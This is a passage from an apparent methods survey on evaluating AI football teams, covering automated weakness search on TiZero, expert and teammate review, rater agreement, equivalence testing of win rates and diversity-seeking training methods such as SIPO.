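Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict future features of the game from agents' internal states. Among five agents from one population, with Elo ratings from 800 to 1,250, stronger agents' internal states gave more accurate predictions. The same was true across the best three agents from each of four training methods.

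The correlation fits the idea that good players anticipate what others will do, as studies of human athletes have found. But it could also arise because better players fall over less and keep control of the ball, which makes their matches easier to predict. Feeding every agent the observations from the same recorded matches would remove this difference in predictability.

### Searching for situations where a strong team fails

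The designer of a probe task has to suspect a weakness before testing for it, and few would think to test whether a strong team shoots into its own goal. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID, a method that automatically searches for situations that expose such weaknesses, and applied it to TiZero. The search uses existing policies and changes where the players and the ball start, so unlike training an exploiter, it needs no new opponent.

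A situation consists of the positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells and, for each cell, keeps the worst situation found so far for TiZero with the ball in that cell. It does this separately for 51 reference policies (48 earlier versions of TiZero and the built-in bot at three difficulty levels), so it can keep up to 8,160 situations.

The search begins with random positions. It then repeatedly picks a stored situation, shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts, and runs the game from there for up to 128 steps. If TiZero does worse in the new situation than in the one stored for that cell and reference policy, the new one replaces it.

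"Worse" here means higher regret, the gap between how well TiZero does and how well the best possible policy would do. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so Samvelyan and colleagues used the reference policies to estimate a lower limit:

regret ≥ V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

V(A, B) is A's average result against B from that situation, where a result is 1 if A scores first, −1 if B does and 0 if nobody scores. Suppose the reference policy scores against TiZero, but nobody scores when TiZero takes over the same side in the same positions. The estimated regret is then 1. If TiZero concedes instead, the estimated regret is 2, the maximum. One situation in the collection reached 1.75.

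In about 90% of the situations the search produced, TiZero did worse than a nominally weaker reference policy. The reference policy scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, even though each situation lasted only 128 steps, about 4% of a full match. The search kept only situations where TiZero did badly, so these figures do not estimate how often it plays badly in ordinary matches. In completely random situations, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies.

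The estimates may also be too high, because each one averages only four repetitions. Suppose TiZero and a reference policy each score half the time in some situation and never concede. In one test out of 256, the reference policy will score all four times and TiZero will not score at all, just by chance. A search that tries many situations will keep some of these chance results. An evaluator should therefore replay the final situations many more times before treating them as weaknesses.

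Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst situations and found several kinds of mistake:

- TiZero's passes to offside teammates wasted attacks in which the reference policies ran at goal and scored.
- It sometimes shot into its own goal without pressure from an opponent.
- Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent moving slowly with the ball could get past three defenders.
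- It shot from narrow angles when a small movement towards the centre would have given it a better chance.
- It ran at goal and shot when a teammate was in a better position to score.

The last mistake is surprising because TiZero made more passes per match than any of the six systems its developers compared it with. All three versions of the built-in bot regularly passed to the better-placed teammate. Evidently, a team can pass often and still miss the most important passes. However, these are selected examples, and the paper does not show how often each mistake happens in full matches.

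*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, the December 2025 thesis that includes this work, describes the weaknesses as "previously unnoticed". Since TiZero had already played so many matches, that is a fair argument for searching for weaknesses automatically.

Some of the situations may never arise in a match. The search can put 20 players almost anywhere, and training would have done little to prepare TiZero for arrangements that good teams never reach. An own goal from such a position is less worrying than one from an ordinary defensive position. An evaluator could compare each situation with positions from recorded matches to identify the unrealistic ones, or start the search from recorded positions and allow only small changes.

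Automated search also depends on its designers' choices, though less than a probe task does. Samvelyan and colleagues varied only positions and set every situation at the start of a match. The search therefore could not find mistakes that TiZero makes only when its players are tired, when it has lost a player to a red card or when it is protecting a late lead. It also measured failure only by goals within 128 steps. A team could keep losing the ball in midfield without conceding in that time, and its regret would be zero.

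Samvelyan and colleagues plan to train further on the situations they find. An evaluator who does this should keep some of them for testing, because a team may learn the right response to particular positions without correcting the underlying mistake.

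## Review by human experts

Samvelyan and colleagues' automated search found situations where TiZero did badly, but someone had to watch them to identify the mistakes. A person watching a match can also notice a tactic that nobody had thought to define for a program to count, as happened when replays revealed the charging tactic.

People can also judge timing. Suppose a winger is free for a second, but the midfielder passes two seconds later, after a defender has caught up. A coach would see a missed chance, even though the event log records a completed pass. A program could detect the delay only after somebody had described what to look for.

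Intent is harder to judge, because a ball that rolls into a teammate's path looks like a deliberate pass. Suppose a team's players kick the ball forward with no regard for their teammates, and 2% of those kicks happen to reach someone running at goal. After 5,000 kicks, about 100 will look like perfect through balls, which is more than enough for a highlights video.

Knowing the result can mislead reviewers too. The same long shot may seem bold if it goes in and wasteful if it misses. A reviewer who knows that a team wins 90% of its matches may find good reasons for whatever its players do.

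### Scenes chosen by the researchers

Researchers often watch the matches themselves and publish a few scenes. For example, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, trained four-legged robots to play with one or two attackers against a defender. Five times a second, a policy chooses whether each robot walks, dribbles, kicks or stops, and in which of eight directions. Separate policies control the legs. Attackers and defenders took turns training against earlier versions of each other.

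Su and colleagues report that the attackers first took simple shots, then learned to use rebounds and adapt their shots to the defender, while the defenders learned to intercept the ball. When there were two attackers, the one on the ball learned to pass or run alone depending on where the ball was and how the defender reacted. Selected scenes illustrate these behaviours, including one from a match between real robots in which one attacker passes to the other, who scores.

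The scenes show that the robots can do these things, and the real match shows that the pass does not depend on a quirk of the simulator. But a few scenes can't establish how often the robots pass or whether the defender's movement affects their choice. The pass is more interesting because the training reward did not directly encourage coordination, but an apparent pass could also be a stray shot that reached a teammate.

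The robots' commands allow a better test. An evaluator could check whether kicks go towards the teammate, as in the humanoid probe task, but here the kick command gives the chosen direction even if the robot misses. The result is clearest when the teammate and the goal lie in different directions. Repeating the test with the defender in different places would show whether the attacker responds to the defender.

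### Professional judgements of corner kicks

More carefully designed reviews exist for human football. *TacticAI* (Wang, Veličković et al., 2024) presents a system that predicts who will touch the ball first after a corner kick, finds similar corners, and suggests changes to the players' positions and movements. The data covered 7,176 Premier League corners. Five experts from Liverpool FC, which helped develop the system, then reviewed its output: three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant.

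For the *TacticAI* preprint, Wang, Veličković and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid bias by telling the experts nothing about the tasks beforehand and hiding the identities of the teams and players. When the experts compared an original corner with an adjusted one, the researchers swapped the two in a random subset of cases, so the adjusted corner was not always on the same side.

In the first task, the experts looked at 50 corners and said whether each was real or generated. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of corners of one kind that a person finds with how often they are right when they name that kind, was 0.60. The researchers take this as evidence that the experts often couldn't tell the difference. But F1 is a poor measure of this. If half the corners were real, someone who called all 50 real would score 0.67 for recognising real corners, higher than any of the five experts.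 That person's balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

The experts also interpreted the question differently, so the average combines answers to several questions. Most looked for something unusual, such as an opponent left in space. One considered only whether the situation could have happened, and so called most corners real. Specialists in corner kicks tried to remember whether they had seen that exact corner.

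A similar problem affected the second task, in which the experts named the players most likely to touch the ball first. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the system's top three included any of the named players, and 79% of predictions were correct. Some experts usually named three to five players, while others rarely named more than one. If the system had picked three of ten attackers at random, it would have matched an expert who named one player 30% of the time, and an expert who named five 92% of the time.

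The experts' ratings of the suggested changes are more convincing. Five experts rated each of 50 changes to the defending team as better (+1), worse (−1) or no different (0). The average rating was 0.7, each expert's average was positive, and a majority favoured the change in 45 cases. But the experts saw only a diagram of the moment of the kick, and no team played the altered corners. The ratings therefore show that staff at the club liked the suggestions, which is weaker evidence than a fall in goals conceded would be.

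Wang, Veličković and colleagues also report a high level of agreement between the experts, based on a statistical test that found no significant difference between their average ratings. But experts can have the same average rating and still disagree about particular corners. If one expert approves of the first 35 of 50 changes and another approves of the last 35, their averages are identical, but they disagree about 30 of the changes.

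### A larger panel and the effect of labels

In *TacEleven*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to review a system that suggests how an attack in open play could have continued. The reviewers were 24 players, nine practitioners such as coaches, and three experts from the French club AJ Auxerre, which worked with the researchers on the system.

In the first questionnaire, the panel saw a real continuation and a generated one side by side, in random order, for each of 50 situations. They could also answer that they couldn't tell which was real. They identified the real continuation 43.49% of the time. A right answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1, and the average score was close to zero, so about 42% of answers must have been wrong and 15% undecided. This is good evidence that the panel couldn't tell the real continuations from the generated ones.

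In the second questionnaire, the researchers used the same situations but labelled which version was real, and asked whether the generated one was better.

| Questionnaire | Raters | Generated version better | Worse | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action, 50 situations | Whole panel | 44% | 27% | 28% |
| One action, 50 situations | Three club experts | 34% | 41% | 24% |
| Several actions, 30 situations | Three club experts | 41% | 31% | 28% |

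On single actions, the whole panel preferred the generated version more often than the real one, while the club experts more often preferred the real one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people with more football knowledge judge more strictly. This is plausible, but three people from one club are too few to establish it. The labels may also have influenced the answers, and leaving them off would have kept people who are impressed by computer-generated tactics, or suspicious of them, from reacting to the label instead of the play.

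The last questionnaire used ten well-known failed attacks from a match between Paris Saint-Germain and Monaco. The panel considered 52.5% of the generated alternatives usable. An attack known to have failed is easy to improve on in hindsight, so this figure probably would not apply to attacks chosen at random.

Both panels judged suggestions for human football, so their ratings do not show how well experts can judge a team trained in Google Research Football or MuJoCo. An evaluator could still adapt the questionnaires to such teams.

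### Ratings from people who played alongside the agents

A teammate may notice things that a spectator misses, such as whether help arrives when needed. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. They then held a tournament in which people played with and against the agents.

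DeepMind (2019) reports that the 40 participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players in a survey. According to PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games*, the participants did not know which players were human, and most of the teammates they preferred were machines.

Participants weren't told which players were human, which reduces one source of bias, but they still knew how their matches had gone. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans, so someone might call an agent collaborative simply because the team won. Comparing ratings from matches with similar scores would help, as would asking participants something more specific, such as whether the teammate protected them while they carried the flag. Some participants may also have guessed which players were agents, since by one measure agents reacted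 to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds and people took 559.

People can also test agents by trying to beat them. Two professional games testers played against a fixed pair of agents and could talk to each other throughout. After 12 hours of practice, they won 25% of games and drew 6.3%, an expected score of about 0.28. A football evaluator could ask experienced players to do the same and to explain which weaknesses they were trying to exploit, since their explanations might be more useful than the score.

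Jaderberg and colleagues also found a way to reduce how much play people have to watch. A program sorted short stretches of play into 32 groups of similar behaviour without being given names for them. The groups included known human tactics, such as waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. Another group, following a teammate who had the flag, became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Reviewers of football teams could watch random examples from each group and name the behaviour, while the program counted how often it occurred.

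### Turning comments into rewards

Human comments can also change how a team plays. In M3HF, Wang and colleagues pause training at regular intervals and show people videos of the current policies. They allow at most five rounds of comments during training to limit the work involved. M3HF's match statistics need careful interpretation.

A language model decides whether each comment applies to one player or to the whole team. It then chooses a reward template and fills in the details. The templates reward players for getting close to something, taking a particular action or reaching a particular state. For example, in a cooking game, someone says that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion. The language model turns this into

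R = −(distance between the red chef and the onion),

so the chef loses less reward by standing closer. The system adds this to the game's own reward, then adjusts its weight according to how well the agents perform. Older comments also lose weight over time, which limits the damage from bad advice.

Turning an expert's comment into a training reward can easily lose the point of the comment. "Run into space" might become a reward for distance from the nearest opponent, but a coach would also want the player to be somewhere useful, at the right time, with a clear path for a pass. An evaluator should therefore show the retrained team to the person who made the comment and ask whether the problem has gone.

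However, that person should not be the only judge of the final team. The team has trained on their advice, and they may be pleased to see it followed even if the play has not improved. New reviewers who have not read the comments would be more independent. They should watch more than a few videos, because a mistake that happens in 10% of matches will be missing from five randomly chosen matches 59% of the time.

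### Using a model as the judge

Human reviewers are slow, so some researchers use a trained model to judge play instead. The method in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws each moment of a Google Research Football match as an overhead diagram, with coloured circles for the players and ball and lines joining players in the same part of the formation. A vision-language model, which compares images with text, then measures how closely the diagram matches a sentence such as "The blue team is performing a coordinated attack."

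If φ(s) is the match between the sentence and the diagram of state s, the extra reward for moving to the next state s′ is

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s).

The team receives extra reward when the match improves, as measured by φ, and loses reward when it gets worse. Suppose γ = 1 and φ goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then to 0.3, and finally to 0, the value that the method assigns to the end of every match. The extra rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and −0.3, which add up to −0.2. Every match that starts at φ = 0.2 gives this same total, however well the team coordinates. The extra reward can therefore help training discover coordinated play, but it does not change which policy is best.

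After every 50 rounds of training, a second model receives a video of a match and the recent scores, and chooses the next sentence from a list of seven. In the paper's example, the model recommends working on formation. Its explanation mentions the scores and gives general football advice, but doesn't mention anything that happened in the video. An evaluator could test whether the video matters by replacing it with one from a different team and checking whether the recommendation changes.

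The paper claims that its policies match human common sense. It supports this with win rates, charts of playing statistics and descriptions of selected play, but not with ratings from people outside the project. It also shows that the model's scores rose during training. Since training rewarded increases in those scores, the rise does not establish that the scores measure what the training sentences describe. One result suggests that they may not, because a team trained with a sentence about good dribbling ended up making many successful passes. The researchers explain that passing helped keep the ball from being intercepted, but the sentence was supposed to encourage dribbling.

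A single diagram of circles and formation lines also does not show which way the ball is moving, so the model has little basis for judging whether a player is dribbling well or has just received a pass.

The best check would be to compare the model's judgements with those of several people on clips not used in training. If people agree with one another much more often than with the model, the model is not ready to replace them. An evaluator should also test how the scores respond to small changes in the diagrams. Reflecting the pitch from left to right should leave a score for coordination almost unchanged, while moving opponents to mark every free teammate should lower a score for passing options. Finally, the model should match people's judgements better than a simple statistic such as the ball's distance from goal, which might explain much of how the model scores attacks.

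TacEleven also relies on a model to choose among several generated attacks before anyone sees them. The questionnaires compared the chosen attacks with what really happened, so they tested the whole system, not the model alone. To test the model separately, the researchers could have asked the panel to compare its choices with attacks picked at random from the same set.

### A protocol for rating clips

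Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a Google Research Football team looks for free teammates when it attacks. The following procedure would avoid most of the problems above:

1. Play 100 matches against a fixed set of opponents and choose one attack at random from each match.
2. Show every attack from above in the same colours, without team names or the score. End the clip as soon as the player on the ball has acted, before the result of the action is visible.
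3. Mix in clips of other teams, and repeat about ten clips later on to see whether the raters give the same answers twice.
4. Have at least three people answer the same written questions on their own, and save their answers before they discuss them.

The questions should be about things the raters can see:

- Was a teammate free to receive a pass?
- Was that teammate in a better position to score than the player on the ball?
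- Did the player on the ball pass, dribble, shoot or do something else?
- Did you notice any other pattern? If so, describe it.

"Did the player mean to pass?" is a poor question because it leads reviewers to guess at intent. The evaluator should explain terms such as "free", for instance with a few example clips that are not in the test.

If the raters watch 100 attacks and find that the player passed to a better-placed teammate in 30% of them, the margin of error from the choice of clips is about 9 percentage points either way. The procedure is less suited to rare behaviour, because more than a third of 100-attack samples will contain no example of something that happens in 1% of attacks.

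### Measuring agreement between raters

The evaluator also needs to know whether the raters agree. For example, two of them could watch the same 40 clips and judge whether a teammate was in a better position to score.

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| First rater: no | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

They agree on 30 of the 40 clips, or 75%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because the first rater says yes 60% of the time and the second 55%. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 51% of the clips. Cohen's kappa measures how far they exceed this:

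κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ = (0.75 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With only 40 clips, the margin of error is about 0.27 either way, so agreement could be anywhere from slight to strong.

The correction matters most when nearly every answer is the same. Suppose both raters say yes to 34 clips, each says yes to 3 more that the other rejects, and they never both say no. They agree on 85% of the clips, but the agreement expected by chance is 86%, so κ is about −0.08. The ratings contain almost no evidence that the raters can recognise the exceptions. This could also happen in a study like TacticAI, where the experts approved of most suggestions, so the evaluator should publish the full table as well as κ.

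With three or more raters, the evaluator can calculate κ for every pair and report the average and the lowest value. If one rater disagrees with all the others, that person may have misunderstood a question or noticed something the others missed, and the written comments may show which. Low agreement among all the raters usually means the question needs rewriting.

Raters who agree can still be wrong, since they may all mistake a lucky bounce for a pass. If several of them describe the same unfamiliar tactic, the evaluator should define it and count how often it occurs in new matches.

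## Testing whether two teams with equal win rates play differently

Suppose two teams each win 60 of 100 matches, and reviewers think one passes more patiently. Before accepting this as a difference in strategy, an evaluator should check that the teams are about equally strong, because a stronger team may pass more just by having the ball more. The evaluator should also check that the difference is larger than the usual difference between two training runs of the same method.

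### Equal against whom

Two teams can be equal in one comparison but not in another. In this invented example, teams X and Y play three opponents and each other, and a draw counts as half a win.

| Opponent | X's expected score | Y's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in bot | 60% | 60% |
| A team that presses | 70% | 45% |
| A team that defends deep | 45% | 70% |
| Each other | 50% | 50% |

X and Y do equally well against the bot, on average and head to head. An evaluator who made only one of these comparisons would call them equal, yet Y struggles much more than X against pressing. The unequal rows suggest that the teams play differently, but not how.

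Equal results against every opponent would be a stricter standard, but two teams could meet it and still play differently. For example, a team that attacks down the left can have the same results as its mirror image. The evaluator should therefore state which comparison came out equal and publish the result against each opponent along with any average.

### Showing that the win rates are equal

A nonsignificant difference in win rate does not show that two teams are equally strong, though it is often read that way. The fewer matches they play, the more likely a test is to miss a real difference. Suppose X wins 60 of 100 matches and Y wins 50 of another 100. The difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.15), but its 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to 24 percentage points, so X could be much stronger.

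An equivalence test requires evidence for a claim of equality. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests whether the true difference is smaller. With a margin of 5 points, the results have to rule out a lead of 5 points or more for either team. The evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies between −5 and +5. This is a test at the 5% level because the interval leaves out 5% at each end.

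If both teams truly win half their matches, each team needs

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 2,165 matches.

The first 1.645 sets the 5% level. The second gives the test 90% power, so it will confirm equality nine times out of ten when the teams really are equal. With this many matches, the measured win rates must be within about 2.5 percentage points of each other to pass.

If both teams win 80% of their matches, 1,386 matches each are enough to confirm equivalence. If they win 40%, draw 20% and lose 40%, a test of their expected scores needs 1,732 each, because draws make the scores less variable. Showing that a head-to-head without draws is within 5 points of even takes only 1,083 matches, since there is one win rate to estimate. But if the true win rates are 2 points apart, a test with 2,165 matches per team will confirm equivalence only about 63% of the time.

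Showing equality against every opponent takes more matches. With ten opponents and 2,165 matches per team against each, two truly equal teams would pass all ten tests only about 35% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 3,500 matches per team against each opponent.

Playing this many matches is practical in a simulator. Song and colleagues estimate that their teams take about a minute to play a full match in Google Research Football. The 4,330 matches needed for two teams and one opponent would take three days if played one after another, or about 45 minutes if 100 ran at once at full speed.

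The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing any results. A margin of five percentage points is the difference between winning 50% and 55% of matches, or about 35 Elo points. That may be small enough for comparing styles but too large for choosing between finalists in a tournament. If the evaluator picked two teams because their recorded win rates were close, the test also needs new matches, because ten teams form 45 pairs and some will look equal by luck.

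### Comparing the play

Once the win rates match, the evaluator can compare behaviour as follows:

1. Choose a few behavioural statistics or probe tasks and write down how to calculate them. Pilot matches can suggest what to measure, but the comparison itself needs new ones.
2. Play both teams against the same opponents from the same starting states, and let each team play equally often in each direction.
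3. Calculate every statistic separately for each match, then compare the teams' averages.
4. Measure several training runs of each method, to see how much teams differ when only the random start has changed.
5. Correct for the number of statistics.
6. Discount any difference that disappears when the pitch is reflected or the players are renumbered.

*Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* takes a similar approach to the first two steps. It uses win rate as the main criterion, supplements it with statistics such as possession and passing, and has teams change ends at half-time.

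The third step matters because passes in the same match are not independent, since an opponent that presses well will spoil many of them. Suppose a team attempts 20 passes in each of 100 matches, and the correlation between the success of any two passes in the same match is 0.05. The 2,000 passes then give only as much information as about 1,026 independent passes, which is 2,000/(1 + 19 × 0.05). Treating all 2,000 as independent would make the margin of error too small.

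The fourth step is essential for claims about training methods, but not for claims about two particular teams. A large enough sample of matches can show that two teams differ, even if each came from a single training run. It can't show that their training methods produce different styles, because two runs of one method might differ just as much. For a claim about methods, the sample size is the number of training runs, which more matches from the same two teams don't increase.

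A permutation test can compare the runs of two methods. Five runs of each method produce ten teams, which can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. If every team from one method passes more than every team from the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, which is the smallest this test can give with five runs of each.

This limits how many statistics an evaluator can test, because correcting for more of them lowers the threshold for significance. Holm's method is a less strict version of the Bonferroni correction. With 11 statistics, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/11 (0.0045), the next smallest with 0.05/10, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With five runs of each method, no difference could be significant. Six runs would be enough, because the smallest possible p-value would be 0.002. With only four statistics, the first threshold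 is 0.0125, and five runs are enough.

For the last step, the evaluator can record the share of attacks down the busier wing. To compare maps of player positions, the evaluator can measure the distance from X's map to Y's and to the mirror image of Y's, and keep the smaller distance. This tends to shrink the gap between X and Y, so comparisons between training runs must use the same method. Pairing players by average position, not by number, keeps a change of numbering from counting as a difference in play. In Google Research Football, however, players differ in speed and accuracy, so giving a slow player the fast striker's job is a real change.

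### A worked example

Suppose two different methods produced teams X and Y, and each team plays 2,200 matches against the same opponent, with no draws. X wins 51.0% and Y wins 50.0%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference is −1.5 to 3.5 points, so their win rates are equal to within 5 points.

The evaluator has already chosen four measures. The last uses a probe task in which a player runs at goal with a free teammate nearby, and measures how much more often the player passes when a defender blocks the run. The evaluator also trains four more teams with each method and checks that their win rates match too. All the numbers are invented.

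| Measure | Team X | Team Y | Range over five runs, X's method | Range over five runs, Y's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per 1,000 steps with the ball | 18 | 12 | 16 to 20 | 10 to 14 |
| Share of attacks down the busier wing | 70% (left) | 70% (right) | 62% to 75% | 60% to 74% |
| Average distance between teammates | 24.0 m | 23.5 m | 22 to 26 m | 21.5 to 25.5 m |
| Increase in passing when a defender blocks the run | 42 points | 5 points | 35 to 47 points | 2 to 12 points |

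The preference for opposite wings disappears once the evaluator treats mirrored sides as the same. The half-metre difference in spacing is not evidence of a different style, because teams trained by the same method differ by up to 4 metres. X is still slightly more spread out than Y if spacing varies from match to match with a standard deviation of 4 metres, since the standard error of the difference is then 0.12 metres.

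On both passing measures, every team trained by X's method has a higher value than every team trained by Y's. Both p-values are therefore about 0.008, below Holm's thresholds of 0.0125 and 0.0167. X and Y play differently, and the same difference holds between the other teams trained by the two methods. The probe task strengthens the evidence from passing frequency that this is a difference in strategy, because X's players respond to a blocked run by passing, while Y's mostly carry on.

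Even if none of the measures had differed, the evaluator could not have concluded that the teams play alike. Supporting that conclusion would require an equivalence test on each behavioural measure, with a margin set for that measure, and the conclusion would apply only to the measures tested.

### A comparison from a published head-to-head

The closest published case outside Google Research Football is a five-a-side match between two teams trained by Bettini and colleagues, one diverse and one with identical policies. The two had done about equally well against the same hand-written opponents. A map of the ball's position across 1,000 matches between them shows it mostly in the half defended by the team with identical policies. The diverse team's attacks were spread across the pitch, while the other team attacked less often and from a smaller area.

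The two teams seem to play differently, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations, such as a difference in strength. Both teams scored in nearly every match against the hand-written opponents, so those opponents were too weak to show which team was stronger. The teams' statistics also come from matches against each other, where more possession for one team means less for the other, and a team stuck in its own half will rarely attack, whatever style it prefers. Measuring both against the same third team that each beats about half the time would separate style from strength.

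### Training different strategies on purpose

Some methods search for several good policies for the same task. In *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019) rewarded differences between the sequences of situations and actions that policies produce, so that an expert could choose from several nearly optimal policies.

Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, developed SIPO, which trains policies one after another. Each new policy πᵢ maximises its expected return J while keeping at least a distance δ from every earlier policy πⱼ:

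maximise J(πᵢ), subject to D(πᵢ, πⱼ) ≥ δ for all j < i.

In the football experiments, the distance D depends on the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball. During training, a policy receives extra reward for reaching situations unlike those of the earlier policies. The weight of this reward rises while the policy is too similar to one of them. One version of SIPO compares situations with a kernel, a function that is largest when two situations are close. The other uses a learned estimate of the Wasserstein distance.

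Fu and colleagues measure positions because different actions can lead to the same play. If an idle player far from the ball acts randomly, two policies can look very different even though the attack is the same. This randomness could inflate measures that compare action distributions, such as system neural diversity.

Their grid example also shows the opposite error. Three routes cross a five-by-five grid from one corner to the other, two close to the diagonal and one along the edge. An action-based measure puts the two diagonal routes 1/2 apart, but a diagonal route and the edge route only 1/8 apart. A position-based measure gives 5.7 and 11.3 for the same pairs, which matches how the routes look.

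*Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) also trains policies one after another, but switches between two rewards. The new policy learns from the game's own reward when an attempt differs enough from what earlier policies would do, and otherwise receives a reward for being different. The original experiments included StarCraft II and simulated robots. The football results come from Fu and colleagues, who reused settings from a StarCraft map, so better tuning might improve them.

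*Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains all the policies together and rewards the volume they span in a space of behaviours. This volume is close to zero when policies duplicate one another, whereas the average distance between policies can be high even if they fall into a few clusters of near-copies.

Fu and colleagues compared these methods in three attacking scenarios in Google Research Football. Each method produced four policies, and the experiment ran three times. The table gives the average win rate, followed by the average number of distinct strategies among the four policies.

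| Method | Three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper | Counterattack | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPO, kernel version | 93%, 3.0 | 70%, 3.3 | 72%, 2.7 |
| SIPO, Wasserstein version | 82%, 3.0 | 41%, 3.0 | 56%, 3.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 94%, 2.0 | 76%, 2.0 | 23%, 1.6 |
| Masood and Doshi-Velez | 93%, 2.7 | 46%, 2.3 | 75%, 1.7 |
| *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* | 83%, 3.0 | Not enough memory | Not enough memory |
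| Ordinary training, repeated from different random starts | 92%, 2.7 | 50%, 1.7 | 71%, 2.0 |

The last row is the most relevant to whether teams with equal results can play differently. With three attackers, ordinary training, which doesn't reward variety, produced an average of 2.7 strategies among four policies. Fu and colleagues call repeated training a strong baseline when only a few policies are needed. With ten policies in this scenario, SIPO's Wasserstein version produced 5.7 strategies and Zhou and colleagues' method produced 2.3.

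Fu and colleagues also list individual win rates, which the averages hide, for seven policies trained with the Wasserstein version of SIPO in the three-attacker scenario. Three of them are close, at 92.3%, 90.7% and 93.2%. In the example shown, the 92.3% policy sends every attacker forward to distract the defender. The 90.7% policy uses a one-two, in which a player passes to a teammate and gets the ball straight back. The 93.2% policy passes quickly and shoots. Of the methods compared, only SIPO found the one-two, and it did so in every run.

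This is the best evidence from Google Research Football that policies with similar win rates can play differently. Still, Fu and colleagues did not test the win rates for equivalence, and each attempt is a single attack against one defender and a goalkeeper. Their other policies are less evenly matched, with win rates from 63.6% to 85.4% for the remaining four in this scenario and from 30.7% to 78.2% for the four corner policies. Fu and colleagues accept weaker policies to get variety, so SIPO finds different strategies more reliably than it finds equally good ones.

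### How Fu and colleagues counted strategies

Fu and colleagues first measured the variety of situations that each set of policies reached, but the scores did not match the replays. In one counterattack run, ordinary training produced four policies that kept passing to the same player, while SIPO produced four different passing routes. The ordinary policies still scored higher for variety, 0.0397 against 0.0378. The researchers explain that shooting from different places can raise this score considerably, while an extra pass between nearby players may barely change it.

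They then compared passing routes. For each step of a winning attack, they recorded the number of the attacker nearest the ball, left out the steps when nobody was close to it, and merged repeats. A one-two between players 1 and 2 becomes 1–2–1. Two policies counted as the same only if their sequences matched exactly. (The researchers had tried the game's own record of who had the ball, but found it highly inaccurate.)

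This method is easy to check, but it can overcount strategies. If player 1 passes to player 2, who shoots, the route is 1–2. If player 1 instead passes to player 3, who shoots from the mirrored position, the route is 1–3, and the method counts it as a new strategy. A single policy may also use several routes. If it chooses one route in 60% of attacks and another in 40%, two of its attacks will follow different routes 48% of the time, so an evaluator who sees one attack from each of two identical copies could easily call the copies distinct.

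The method can also undercount, because it ignores where players move and how quickly they pass. One could fix the overcounting by recording the routes from several hundred attacks by each policy, counting mirrored routes as the same, and comparing how often each route occurs. Splitting one policy's attacks into two random halves and comparing the halves would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

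### Holding performance at a target

*DGPO* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is a closer fit for finding different strategies with similar scores. It trains one network, which receives a code z that selects the strategy to play. Training first improves performance while keeping the strategies distinct. Once performance reaches a chosen target, training maximises the difference between strategies while keeping performance at or above the target.

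Their measure of diversity compares each strategy with its nearest neighbour:

DIV = average over z of min over z′ ≠ z of KL(ρ_z ‖ ρ_z′),

where ρ_z is the distribution of situations that strategy z reaches. Chen and colleagues tested why the minimum matters on a task with three strategies but only two best solutions. With a measure averaged over the whole set, training stopped encouraging variety while two of the strategies were still alike.

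Chen and colleagues tested the method on StarCraft, simple navigation tasks and Atari games, but not on football. In StarCraft, one of the three strategies attacks head-on, while the other two alternate between attacking and retreating, one drifting up the screen and the other down. Mirrored strategies like these need attention because counting the pair once would leave two strategies instead of three. The performance target is only a minimum, so an evaluator would still have to test whether the strategies' win rates are equal.

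*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes each policy's reward according to what the rest of the population does. On tasks where policies learn from images, the paper reports that this method performs about as well as ordinary training and produces substantially more varied behavior.

### The five released policies

Song and colleagues released five eleven-a-side policies with their 2023 study, chosen to represent different styles.

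| Policy | How it trained | Style or skills reported |
|---|---|---|
| beat_bot | Against the hardest built-in bot only | Exploits the bot's faults |
| group_pressure | With rewards for defending | Puts heavy pressure on the opponent in possession |
| offensive_passer | Against group_pressure and some of its earlier versions | Passes well |
| defensive_passer | As an exploiter in the final stage of population training | Passes, with better general skills |
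| current_best | As the newest main team in the final stage | Passes, with better general skills |

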